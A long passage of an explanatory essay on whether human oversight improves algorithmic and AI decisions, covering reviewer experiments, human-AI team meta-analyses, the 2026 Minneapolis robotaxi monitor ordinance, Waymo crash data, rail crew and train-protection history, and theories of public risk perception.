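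The predictions were less accurate when people could adjust them. The average error was 18.0 percentiles in the group that could make changes and 17.4 in the group that could not, a small but statistically significant difference. Participants who could make changes altered 63% of the estimates. They also rated their confidence in their own predictions higher, at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 in the other group.

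Sele and Chugunova were most concerned about the large errors. A human who is supposed to act as an emergency brake should adjust the worst estimates more often than the others, and by more. Participants adjusted the worst quarter of estimates, which were at least 26 percentiles off, 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the others. They also made smaller changes to them.

This result may partly reflect the task. The participants had only the same nine facts about each student as the model, so a profile that misled the model would probably mislead them too. They also never found out how accurate their earlier predictions had been, so they couldn't learn when to trust the model. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts, or people with other information, might do better. They add that people monitoring more complex systems might do worse, because a person can't process everything such a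 system takes into account.

Most participants still thought that a human should nearly always monitor algorithms that make important decisions. On a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), the average answer was 75. They may not have realised that human changes reduce accuracy, or they may have been willing to accept lower accuracy in exchange for oversight. Sele and Chugunova point out that the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

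### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments used different measures of performance, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

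On average, people working with AI did much better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When the AI was better than the human, adding the human lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. When the human was better, the combination beat both by 0.46.

The break-even formula predicts roughly this pattern, since a person who is worse than the system at the task will usually be worse at spotting its errors too. The comparison with AI alone matters most when deciding whether to add a reviewer to a system that already works. The comparison with a human alone helps in deciding whether to buy the system.

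Most of these experiments used older AI systems. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI and hardly overlaps with the first review. Humans working with AI again did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain mistakes.

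The strongest challenge to the 2024 review concerns the design of the experiments it covered. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined its 74 papers and found that participants in a typical experiment worked through about 30 cases in a single session without learning which answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback. When people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's outputs, the combination tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = 0.30), although the uncertainty range includes no gain. When they got explanations without feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31). None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so another difference between them could explain these results.

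Feedback doesn't always teach people to disregard poor algorithmic advice. In an experiment reported in The Parliament Magazine article, people failed to learn this even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Feedback is also scarce in some of the jobs where people most want a human reviewer. A radiologist may eventually learn that a patient had cancer, but a recruiter rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

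Studies of doctors have found similar results. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Later studies were somewhat more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one trial that found a modest improvement, and other work suggesting that doctors benefit more when they have training in AI or a workflow designed for collaboration. But written cases leave out much of what a doctor can learn from seeing a patient in person, so a model's high score on them doesn't show that it would do better than a doctor with a real patient.

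### Where a human does help

Adding a human reviewer can lower accuracy on one task and raise it on another, even when the AI is equally accurate on both. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. When they classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

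The people looking at birds cut the error rate from 27% to 10%, so by the formula they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. The people reading hotel reviews raised the rate from 27% to 31%, so they must have overruled at least 5% of the AI's correct answers, and more if they corrected any errors.

Even a skilled human can correct a machine only if the two make different mistakes. If a radiologist and an AI each find 90% of tumours but miss the same 10%, the radiologist can't correct any of the AI's misses. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* calls it complementarity when the human and the machine together do better than either could alone.

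Reviewers are more useful when they see only the cases the AI is likely to get wrong. If an AI's confidence is accurate, an answer it is 99% sure of has a 1% chance of being wrong. The reviewer from the first example would do more harm than good on that case, but should look at any case where the chance of error is above 3.2%. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and have people decide the rest. This was more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The approach depends on the AI's confidence being accurate, because nobody reviews the answers it is confident about but gets wrong.

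The best-known success comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly divided 105,934 women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

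Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women correctly got the all-clear. With AI, slightly fewer cancers came to light between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), but this difference could be due to chance.

The trial shows that people and AI can work very well together in ordinary medical practice. It did not test AI alone, so it does not show that the radiologists improved on the AI. It also does not show that more human review is better, since many women in the AI group had one radiologist look at their scan instead of two.

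### Can a human make a bad system look safe?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that oversight rules can do harm even when the reviewers themselves do none. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight, and concluded that most research contradicts the documents' assumption that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. Under these rules, officials approve algorithms they would never allow to run alone, because a person will be checking. The public gets a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the reviewer gets the blame.

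In Green's example, the Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies that had supplied the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", but had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. With an error rate that high, almost any reviewer passes the break-even test. The reviewer from the first example would reduce the error rate to 67%. So a reviewer can make a system safer and still leave it far too unreliable to use.

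Oversight rules may also be contradictory. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a score that predicts reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Green points out that the score is useless unless it changes some sentences, which is what the court wanted to prevent. Under some official guidance, decisions should count as fully automated if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, which could encourage reviewers to disagree for the sake of it. If a system is wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer overrules 5% of its outputs, at least three in every five of those overrides must be mistakes.

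Others have replied that oversight fails when it is badly designed, and that regulators can find out whether it works. The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites cases where operators caught a machine's errors, and Green also cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. The Parliament Magazine's article proposes that the law require a randomised trial of oversight for each high-risk use of AI, and that nobody be allowed to use a system in its current form if the trial shows that people cannot prevent its biases.

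Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe how such a test could work. Overseers would monitor a system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, stepped in when necessary and overrode the right decisions. This would in effect measure *c* and *f*. Legal duties of oversight might end up relying on a simpler checklist, covering whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button, which a company could pass even if its overseer never caught an error.

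But proper tests are expensive, and the results may not carry over to another workplace or a new version of the system. Sometimes, as with fairness, people disagree about what counts as an error. Testing also takes longer when errors are rare. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, testers need about 5,000 outputs to see how a reviewer handles 100 mistakes. They could save time by planting extra mistakes, but people notice common errors more easily than rare ones, so the reviewer would probably do better in the test than on the job.

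Green also wants agencies to publish evidence that oversight works and win public approval before they use an algorithm. But a good test result would not satisfy Green in every case. Some critics of facial recognition object to police surveillance itself, and would object even more if the technology never made a mistake. In Green's view, a reviewer who caught every error would make such a system harder to oppose.

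## What happened when officials tried to keep a human on board robotaxis and trains?

Minnesota law barely addresses driverless cars. The state's traffic rules rely on somebody behind the wheel to take responsibility after a crash or when the police pull the car over, as MPR News' *Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions as Waymo test-driving continues* (2026) explains. In 2025, a state task force recommended allowing driverless vehicles under new rules, but legislators couldn't agree on any. According to Axios' *Debate over driverless cars heats up at Minnesota's Capitol* (2026), Waymo and other companies backed a bill to allow driverless vehicles, while unions backed one that would require a human driver for now. After both bills failed, the debate moved to Minneapolis, where Waymo had been testing a few cars since November 2025 with a driver in each.

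### The Minneapolis ordinance

In September 2026, four of Minneapolis's 13 council members proposed that every robotaxi carry a human monitor. Rogelberg (2026), in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, reports that the monitor would need a driving licence and "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration", and would earn at least the minimum wage. Companies would also need a licence from the city. The rules would take effect in October 2027.

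The sponsors' reasons were traffic safety and the incomes of thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers. On safety, council members pointed to the cars' behaviour in unusual conditions. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked streets where the traffic lights had gone out, and the company had to suspend its service. Waymos in some cities had also driven past stopped school buses.

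The case for protecting jobs was more detailed. *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars* (Timar-Wilcox, 2026) quotes a statement in which the sponsors warned that drivers and their families "could begin to lose income to big tech companies". Jamal Osman, one of the four sponsors, represents a ward with a large East African community and many rideshare drivers. Osman argued that these drivers spend their earnings in Minneapolis, while money spent on Waymo rides goes back to Silicon Valley. Well before the ordinance existed, Osman predicted that Waymo would "put thousands of people out of work", as reported in the Star Tribune's *Some Minneapolis City Council members want to stop Waymo driverless cars*.

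Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban on autonomous vehicles". The company had an obvious interest in describing it that way, but the economics support that description. An ordinary rideshare trip needs one paid person. Under the ordinance, a robotaxi trip would need one too, plus the sensors and software meant to replace that person. Waymo also said that driverless taxis would help people who can't drive. Disability advocates had told the legislature that the cars could spare them discrimination by human rideshare drivers. The cycling group BikeMN takes this point seriously in its *connected and autonomous vehicles policy position*, even though it wants a cautious, phased introduction.

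Supporters saw the ordinance partly as a stopgap. Robin Wonsley, another sponsor, called it a "very basic protection" while the city worked on fuller rules, and said the 2027 start date left room for changes.

A committee passed the ordinance by 7 votes to 4 on September 29, with two members absent, and the full council approved it on October 1 (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles*). Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it within days. On October 15, seven members voted to override the veto and five voted against (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*), but an override needed nine votes.

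In the veto statement, Frey said that requiring a driver in a driverless car doesn't make sense and that Minneapolis is open to new technology, according to KYMA's *Minneapolis Mayor vetoes new robotaxi rules* (2026). MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026) reported that a spokesperson said Frey considered the ordinance "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to take away the city's power to make such rules. The city had already opposed such a move in March, when it wrote to the legislature against part of a bill that would have stopped any municipality from regulating autonomous vehicles (City of Minneapolis, 2026). Frey wanted the state to take the lead, and called for "thoughtful regulation for safety".

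None of these objections depends on whether a monitor prevents crashes, because a rule can work as a ban, or provoke the state, however good the monitors are. The argument about jobs doesn't depend on it either, because drivers can lose work even to a very safe car. Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, judged that safety was a big part of the proposal but that protecting drivers' jobs was a bigger one. The policy's name, "Workers Drive Minneapolis", fits that reading.

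After the override failed, Wonsley promised to keep working on rules that put "workers and local government in the driver's seat". That same week, the council in neighbouring St. Paul asked its planning commission to study possible rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protection, MPR News reported.

### How safe are the cars without a monitor?

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places between 2021 and 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes that injured someone.

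A fair comparison is difficult because, until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even scrapes that an ordinary driver would ignore, while about half of crashes involving human drivers go unreported. The IIHS researchers read the companies' reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They kept 22% of 736 crashes across all companies, including 64 that involved a Waymo with no human supervising.

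If the researchers were too generous to the companies, the 68% is too high. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes, 68% fewer than the about 200 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. But even if the researchers had wrongly thrown out another 64 Waymo crashes, the cars would still have crashed 36% less often than people.

Waymo's own comparison covers far more driving (271.3 million miles through June 2026) and shows 82% fewer crashes with injuries, very close to the IIHS figure, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% figure is based on few events, about 3 serious crashes where Waymo would expect 58 from human drivers. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists, which bears on BikeMN's worry that developers test these cars mainly to protect the people inside.

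The two comparisons agree much less about individual cities.

| | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, compared with human drivers | Waymo: crashes with injuries, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

IIHS found no advantage in Austin, but Waymo only began operating there, on a limited basis, in 2024, so the sample was small. Waymo's figure for Austin covers 21 million miles, most of them driven after the IIHS study period ended. The columns also cover different kinds of crash.

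Much of the variation in Waymo's column comes from differences in the crash rate for human drivers. Waymo's own rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Its estimate for human drivers, adjusted for where in each city its cars drive most, ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The 90% figure for San Francisco therefore depends heavily on how well Waymo has estimated the human rate there. The company acknowledges that no perfect comparison is available.

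For Minneapolis, the larger problem is the weather. The cities in both comparisons have mild winters, and Waymo was still testing how its cars handle Minnesota winters when the council voted. Unions that represent rideshare drivers argue that the cars can't cope with severe weather, a claim that the crash figures from Phoenix and Los Angeles neither support nor refute.

The council also lacked a ready alternative to the monitor. An audited crash rate requires counts of both crashes and miles, and federal rules require companies to report only the crashes. Waymo discloses its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, so outsiders can't work out how often those companies' cars crash. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion. Minneapolis could have made mileage reports a condition of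 the city licence the ordinance would have created. But there were no state rules in place, so members who voted for the monitor chose a visible safeguard when the alternative was very little protection.

### Situations that averages hide

In November 2026, California ordered Waymo off its freeways. The company's overall safety record could not have settled whether its cars were safe there, because its comparison leaves freeways out of the human figures. A car can be much safer than people on city streets and still handle another kind of road badly. Waymo had recalled its whole American fleet over a software fault that affected how the cars drove through freeway work zones. MPR News links this case, among others, to critics' safety concerns.

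Some failures rarely show up in crash statistics. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, and one that blocks a street during a power cut may delay an ambulance without touching another vehicle. These cases are the best argument for human monitors, since a person in the driver's seat could stop for the bus or steer the stalled car to the kerb.

They also suggest narrower remedies. A regulator can keep the cars off one type of road, or out of service in heavy snow, until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. This deals with the known weakness without paying someone to sit through thousands of uneventful trips, but it does nothing about undiscovered ones.

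### What a monitor does on each trip

A monitor could prevent some crashes during a trip and perhaps cause others. Having a monitor on board could also affect the number of crashes by changing how many trips robotaxis make.

There is little direct evidence on whether having a human on board makes robotaxis safer. IIHS counted 25 police-reportable crashes in which a person was supervising a Waymo and 64 in which no one was. The study gives no mileage for the supervised cars, so we can't tell from these counts which arrangement is safer. Even crash rates per mile wouldn't settle the question, because companies tend to put people in the cars when the software or the city is new.

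Research on other vehicles gives some reason to doubt that a human monitor makes a robotaxi safer. IIHS warns that drivers who supervise partly automated cars get bored and often trust the technology too much. A paid monitor with training and a limited shift might do better than these ordinary motorists. But the operator in the 2018 crash that killed Elaine Herzberg was also there to supervise, and stopped paying attention within 20 minutes. Like any reviewer of an accurate system, a monitor can also do harm by stepping in when the car is right.

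Whether a human monitor would help also depends on the kinds of crash that remain. Of the roughly 183 crashes with injuries in Waymo's data, 88 are front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. Robotaxis have cut these by only 48%, compared with 96% for collisions at intersections. The figures don't show how often the Waymo hit the car ahead and how often another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. If most were hit from behind, a monitor with a brake pedal could have done little about them.

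### What a monitor does to the number of trips

The second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose that, without a monitor rule, robotaxis would drive 100 million miles in a city. At the rates in the IIHS study, they would have about 128 police-reportable crashes, compared with about 400 for human drivers over the same distance. Suppose also that monitors would prevent a quarter of the robotaxis' crashes, though no study shows that they would prevent that many. If the robotaxis still drove all 100 million miles, crashes would fall from 128 to 96.

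But monitors cost money, so the company would raise fares or run fewer cars. Suppose 10.5 million of the miles go back to human drivers. Those miles would produce about 42 crashes, and the 89.5 million still driven by monitored robotaxis would produce about 86. The total would be 128, the same as without monitors. If more miles went back to human drivers, the rule would cause more crashes than it prevents.

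In general, let *r* be the robotaxi's crash rate as a fraction of the human rate, *p* the share of its crashes that a monitor prevents, and *s* the share of its miles that return to human drivers. The average crash rate with the rule is *r*(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) + *s*, and without the rule it is *r*. The rule therefore raises the number of crashes when

*s* > *rp* / (1 − *r* + *rp*)

When *r* is 0.32 and *p* is 0.25, the threshold is 0.08 / 0.76, or about 10.5%. The table shows the threshold for other values.

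| Share of robotaxi crashes that a monitor prevents | All police-reportable crashes (*r* = 0.32) | Crashes with injuries (*r* = 0.19) | Police-reportable crashes in San Francisco (*r* = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 31.7% |
| 50% | 19.0% | 10.5% | 48.1% |
| 100% | 32.0% | 19.0% | 65.0% |

On the overall figures, even a monitor who prevented every robotaxi crash would make travel less safe if about a third of the miles went back to human drivers. The safer the robotaxi, the smaller the shift needed to cancel out the monitor's benefit. Where robotaxis are no safer than human drivers, as IIHS found in Austin, losing miles to human drivers does no harm, so any useful monitor improves safety. The case against the rule therefore depends on robotaxis being much safer than human drivers in Minneapolis, which nobody had yet shown.

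The calculation also assumes that a human would drive every mile a robotaxi doesn't. Some riders would take a bus or stay at home, which raises the threshold. And the calculation treats rideshare drivers as average drivers, although they may be better or worse.

A monitor might also bring in riders. In a Pew Research Center poll from February 2026, which Rogelberg cites, 71% of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car. If a monitor in the front seat reassured enough of them, the monitored cars would drive more miles, and both effects would work in the rule's favour. The poll doesn't show how likely this is, because people who are uncomfortable with the cars might not ride in them even with a monitor. Only 5% of Americans had ever ridden in a driverless car, according to the headline of Pew's report, so most people were imagining the experience,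 and some might change their minds after a ride.

In Minneapolis, however, the company's response mattered more than the riders'. If Waymo stayed away, as it said it would, no rider could choose a monitored robotaxi, however good the monitors were. Human drivers would cover the miles its cars would have driven, or those trips would not happen. On the IIHS figures, each mile driven by a human instead would carry about three times the risk of a crash.

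Residents would never see the crashes that driverless cars could have prevented as a failure of the rule. Waymo had no customers in Minneapolis, so crashes would stay at the level the city was used to, and nobody could identify the people whom driverless cars would have spared. A crash in an unmonitored robotaxi would have a victim and would probably make the news. An elected official has good reason to fear robotaxi crashes more than the crashes robotaxis would have prevented, even when the robotaxi crashes do less harm.

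### Two people in the cab of a freight train

American railways had already had a similar argument over whether freight trains need a second crew member. An engineer drives the train, and a conductor usually rides along in the cab. In July 2013, an oil train that a single crew member had parked for the night rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. The disaster strengthened the unions' long campaign for a law requiring two people on every train.

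The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety in the United States, proposed a minimum crew size for trains in 2016. In the proposal, it admitted that it had no reliable or conclusive statistics on whether trains with one crew member were more or less safe than trains with more. Almost all the American trains it could study had two people on board, so there was little to compare them with.

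Most commenters supported a crew-size rule. The agency withdrew the proposal anyway in 2019, arguing that the evidence did not justify a rule, and tried to prevent states from making their own. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2021. In April 2024, after receiving more than 13,500 further comments, the agency issued a rule requiring two people on most trains. Railway companies challenged it in court.

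The regulator proposed the rule, dropped it and then adopted it, without ever obtaining good data on one-person crews. The administration in Washington changed, and with it the agency's view of who bore the burden of proof. In 2019, the agency held that supporters of the rule had to show that a second person makes trains safer. In 2024, it put more of the burden on railways that wanted to run trains with one person. Minneapolis faced the same choice with even less evidence, since neither side had measured what a monitor in a robotaxi achieves.

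The large number of comments should not count as a poll, because railway workers had an obvious reason to write in and unions organised many of them to do so. But the workers also knew the work. A conductor can walk back along a train that has stopped unexpectedly, set handbrakes, or separate the cars so that an ambulance can get through a blocked crossing. These tasks need a second person, but that person doesn't have to have stayed alert for hours in case the engineer made a mistake. A robotaxi monitor has fewer such tasks, although moving a stalled car during a power cut is one.

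The railways replied that technology already did much of the second person's job. After a collision in California in 2008, Congress had required many lines to install positive train control, which brakes a train automatically if the engineer misses a signal or goes too fast. The companies also pointed to the cost. Paying a second person could make rail freight more expensive and shift some goods to lorries, which can endanger other road users. The same concern applies to robotaxis, where the alternative is human drivers.

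### When the public wanted more automation

In Britain, the public pressed for an automatic system that could override the driver. After a collision at Clapham Junction killed 35 people in 1988, the official inquiry under Anthony Hidden recommended Automatic Train Protection (ATP) for the national network. ATP continuously monitors a train's speed and brakes if the driver goes too fast or is about to pass a red signal. British Rail tried it on two lines. By the mid-1990s, the railway's managers had concluded that installing it everywhere would cost far more for each life saved than they could justify, and ministers accepted this.

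The government chose a cheaper device, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which works only at particular points on the track. It brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast, but it can't always stop a very fast train in time. Regulations made in the summer of 1999 required TPWS. On October 5, before the railway had installed it, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit an express, killing 31 people.

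Survivors, bereaved families and much of the press demanded full ATP. In 2001, a joint inquiry under John Uff and Lord Cullen supported going ahead with TPWS, which the railway could install within a few years, and recommended full protection on the faster lines later, through a new European system. It did so even though each life saved would cost far more than Britain would normally spend to save one.

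In this case, the public wanted the safeguard that experts also considered more effective on each trip, but the experts objected to its price. They also reasonably argued that a system that prevents most collisions from 2003 can save more lives over a decade than one that prevents nearly all of them from 2010. Neither side wanted to rely on a second person in the cab to watch the signals.

Ladbroke Grove is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply want humans in charge. The crash had shown them a human error that a machine could have corrected, and ATP did not threaten drivers' jobs because a driver would stay in the cab. In the other two disputes, keeping the human also preserved a paid job. The safety concerns of the Minneapolis council and the rail unions could still be sincere, but better crash data would not have satisfied everyone who supported the rules.

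Distrust of companies played a part in both Britain and the United States. Britain had recently broken up and privatised its railway, and many people suspected that the new owners put profit before safety. To them, a calculation that ATP cost too much sounded like an excuse. Wonsley spoke of holding "big tech accountable", and Waymo's safety figures came partly from Waymo. People who distrust a company have reason to discount evidence it controls, and they may prefer a safeguard they can see, such as a driver behind the windscreen. An independent audit could answer that concern if the auditor had access to the crash reports and the mileage. The city would need a separate policy to help drivers who lose work, such as a levy on robotaxi trips to support them.

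## Is the preference a mistake about risk or a judgement about something else?

Two residents of a city may both want a monitor in every robotaxi. One thinks the cars crash more often than human drivers. The other accepts that they crash less, but thinks no company should run machines on public streets without a person present to answer for them. A poll would count both as the same opinion, even though good evidence that the cars crash less would change only the first resident's mind.

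### What makes a risk frightening

The psychologist Paul Slovic spent years asking people how dangerous they thought various activities and technologies were. Sunstein reviewed Slovic's collected papers in *The Laws of Fear* and concluded from them that ordinary people often get risks wrong in predictable ways.

One reason is that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. In one study, researchers told people how many Americans died in car accidents each year (about 50,000 at the time) and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. People overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes, botulism and murder, and underestimated deaths from quieter ones such as stroke, asthma and diabetes. Similarly, a video of a robotaxi driving past a stopped school bus is easier to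 remember than a crash rate.

When an outcome is frightening enough, people also think about how bad it would be and hardly at all about how likely it is. They will pay more for flight insurance that covers only terrorism than for insurance that covers every cause, including terrorism. Discussing a very unlikely danger tends to make people more worried, even if most of what they hear is trustworthy assurance that the risk is tiny.

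Dread matters too. People will pay more to prevent a death from cancer than a sudden, unexpected one. Sunstein thinks it reasonable to give extra weight to deaths that involve special suffering. But he warns that "dread" can be an empty explanation, since saying that people fear something because they dread it only restates that they fear it.

A sense of control has the opposite effect. People worry less about skiing, which they choose, than about food preservatives, which they don't, even though skiing is more dangerous. This doesn't explain why people want a human monitor in a robotaxi, because the monitor gives the passenger no control. Margolis (1997), in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, asks how many people would be frightened to have a chauffeur because they were no longer driving. Passengers may care more about having someone like them in control than about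 being in control themselves.

Slovic also found that trust is much easier to lose than to gain. Participants in one study judged how 45 invented news events about nuclear power would affect their trust. Many thought an accident at a plant in another state would have a powerful effect, but a year without safety problems would make little difference. This is a problem for statistical safeguards, because a long run of uneventful trips is the kind of evidence they produce.

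### Do people know why they are afraid?

Experts mostly rank risks by the number of deaths they expect, while other people also care whether a risk is involuntary, unfairly shared, potentially catastrophic or likely to fall on future generations. Slovic calls the public's broader view a "rival rationality" that experts should respect.

Sunstein doubts that the evidence supports this. The researchers asked participants to rate each hazard on factors such as fairness and control, which participants had not raised themselves. The factors also explain the results poorly. Of 90 hazards, participants ranked smoking 9th and marijuana 85th, and it is hard to see how smoking could be so much less voluntary or less fair. They may simply have believed that smoking kills many people and marijuana kills few.

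Margolis suspects that many of the reasons people give for their fears are justifications they find afterwards. A standard list of 19 factors that make a risk more worrying includes dread, lack of control and lack of trust, but leaves out the amount of harm people expect, which nobody really thinks is irrelevant. The list is long enough to justify almost any fear. For example, a risk counts as more worrying if its victims are identifiable, but also if they aren't, because it is then uncertain or poorly understood.

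Even distrust may result from fear. Polls in the 1990s showed that Americans were losing trust in government and companies but still trusted doctors and scientists. Yet panels of eminent doctors and scientists had little effect when they tried to reassure the public about disputed hazards. Margolis infers that people sometimes distrust a source because they can't believe what it tells them. If so, some of the distrust of robotaxi companies may come from fear of the cars, and an independent auditor might not reduce it much.

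Margolis's own explanation is that people often notice only the danger or only the benefit. Sunstein repeats Margolis's example of New York parents who demanded the removal of asbestos from schools, although experts considered the risk small. The parents changed their minds when the work closed the schools for weeks. They had learned nothing new about asbestos, but they could now see how disruptive removing it was. Support for robotaxi monitors might fall in the same way if riders saw the monitors' wages as a separate charge on the bill.

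### Fear as a view about how society should work

People with different politics fear different things, which we might not expect if fear were only a matter of faulty mental shortcuts. In Slovic's surveys, white men rated almost every risk lower than other groups did, and most of the difference came from about 30% of them, who tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative. Sunstein points out that these answers don't show whether the men thought harm was less likely or just worried less about it.

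*Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (Kahan, 2008) puts such differences at the centre of a rival theory. Kahan calls Sunstein's view the "irrational weigher" theory. In this theory, people try to weigh costs against benefits but lack the time, information or skill to do it properly, so they go by their feelings and make mistakes. In Kahan's own "cultural evaluator" theory, people are often judging what it would mean for society to treat an activity as dangerous, and their feelings help them see which position fits their values.

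Egalitarians, for example, tend to worry about pollution and nuclear waste, because calling them dangerous also condemns industries they blame for inequality. Individualists, who value free markets and private choice, tend to dismiss the same risks but worry that gun control will leave them defenceless. Vivid events affect the two groups differently. After a school shooting, some people think of the dead children and become more afraid of guns, while others think of the staff, who were not legally allowed to bring guns to school, and become more afraid of gun control.

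Some of these preferences don't depend on beliefs about harm. In one survey, 87% of people who opposed stricter gun control agreed that it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection even if gun control greatly reduced crime.

Kahan, Slovic and three colleagues tested the two theories with nanotechnology. About 80% of their participants had heard little or nothing about it, but almost 90% had an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. Feelings had more influence on people who already knew something about nanotechnology, and also on people who received information before giving their opinion. If feelings were a substitute for knowledge, they should have had less influence on both groups. The first result is weak evidence, because people with strong feelings about a technology may be more likely to read about it. The second is stronger,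 but Kahan describes the study as far from conclusive.

The two theories lead to different advice for regulators. If people are irrational weighers, governments should leave decisions about risk to experts whom politicians can't easily overrule. This wouldn't override any view the public would want to keep, since people would give up their fears if they could think them through. Officials also shouldn't try to argue people out of exaggerated fears. Kahan quotes a later book in which Sunstein suggests they "change the subject" instead.

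If people are cultural evaluators, experts may know how many deaths to expect from a hazard, but they have no special insight into which values the law should express. Regulators can still try to persuade people, as long as accepting the facts doesn't feel like betraying their own side. Kahan reports that individualists take evidence of climate change more seriously when nuclear power is part of the proposed solution. Similarly, someone who resents technology companies might find crash figures easier to accept from a city inspector who can shut the service down.

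Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, do see one good argument for leaving decisions to experts. Cost-benefit analysis hides the fact that the law is taking sides between ways of life, and hiding this may prevent a bitter fight over whose values the law should endorse.

### Can a value excuse a false belief?

Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replies that culture is one of the ways limited reasoning misleads people, so Kahan's theory isn't really an alternative. Much of the difference between cultural groups comes from social influence. *The Laws of Fear* describes how someone who doesn't know whether a thing is dangerous adopts a trusted friend's opinion. A third person hears two people agree and is persuaded, and a fourth would need a lot of confidence to disagree with all three. Soon the whole circle believes it, though perhaps none of them has examined the evidence.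 Another circle can reach the opposite conclusion in the same way.

Kahan and Slovic (2006) argue in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that anyone genuinely committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss the public's beliefs about risk as failures of reasoning.

A later experiment partly supports both sides. In 2017, Kahan and other researchers showed people a table of results that was tricky to interpret. Some were told it was about a skin cream, and those who were good with numbers were more likely to interpret it correctly, whatever their politics. Others were told it was about gun control, and for them, being good with numbers helped much more when the correct answer suited their politics. So the mistakes didn't come just from a lack of skill or effort, as a simple version of Sunstein's theory would predict, but they were still mistakes.

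The main objection to Kahan is that a value can't make a false belief true. Resentment of technology companies, for example, is not evidence about whether monitors prevent crashes. If a resident wants monitors only because he falsely believes they prevent many crashes, a regulator who rejects them is correcting an error, even if the resident's politics made the error attractive. If the resident would still want monitors after learning the truth, he must have another reason, and other people can ask whether it is a good one.

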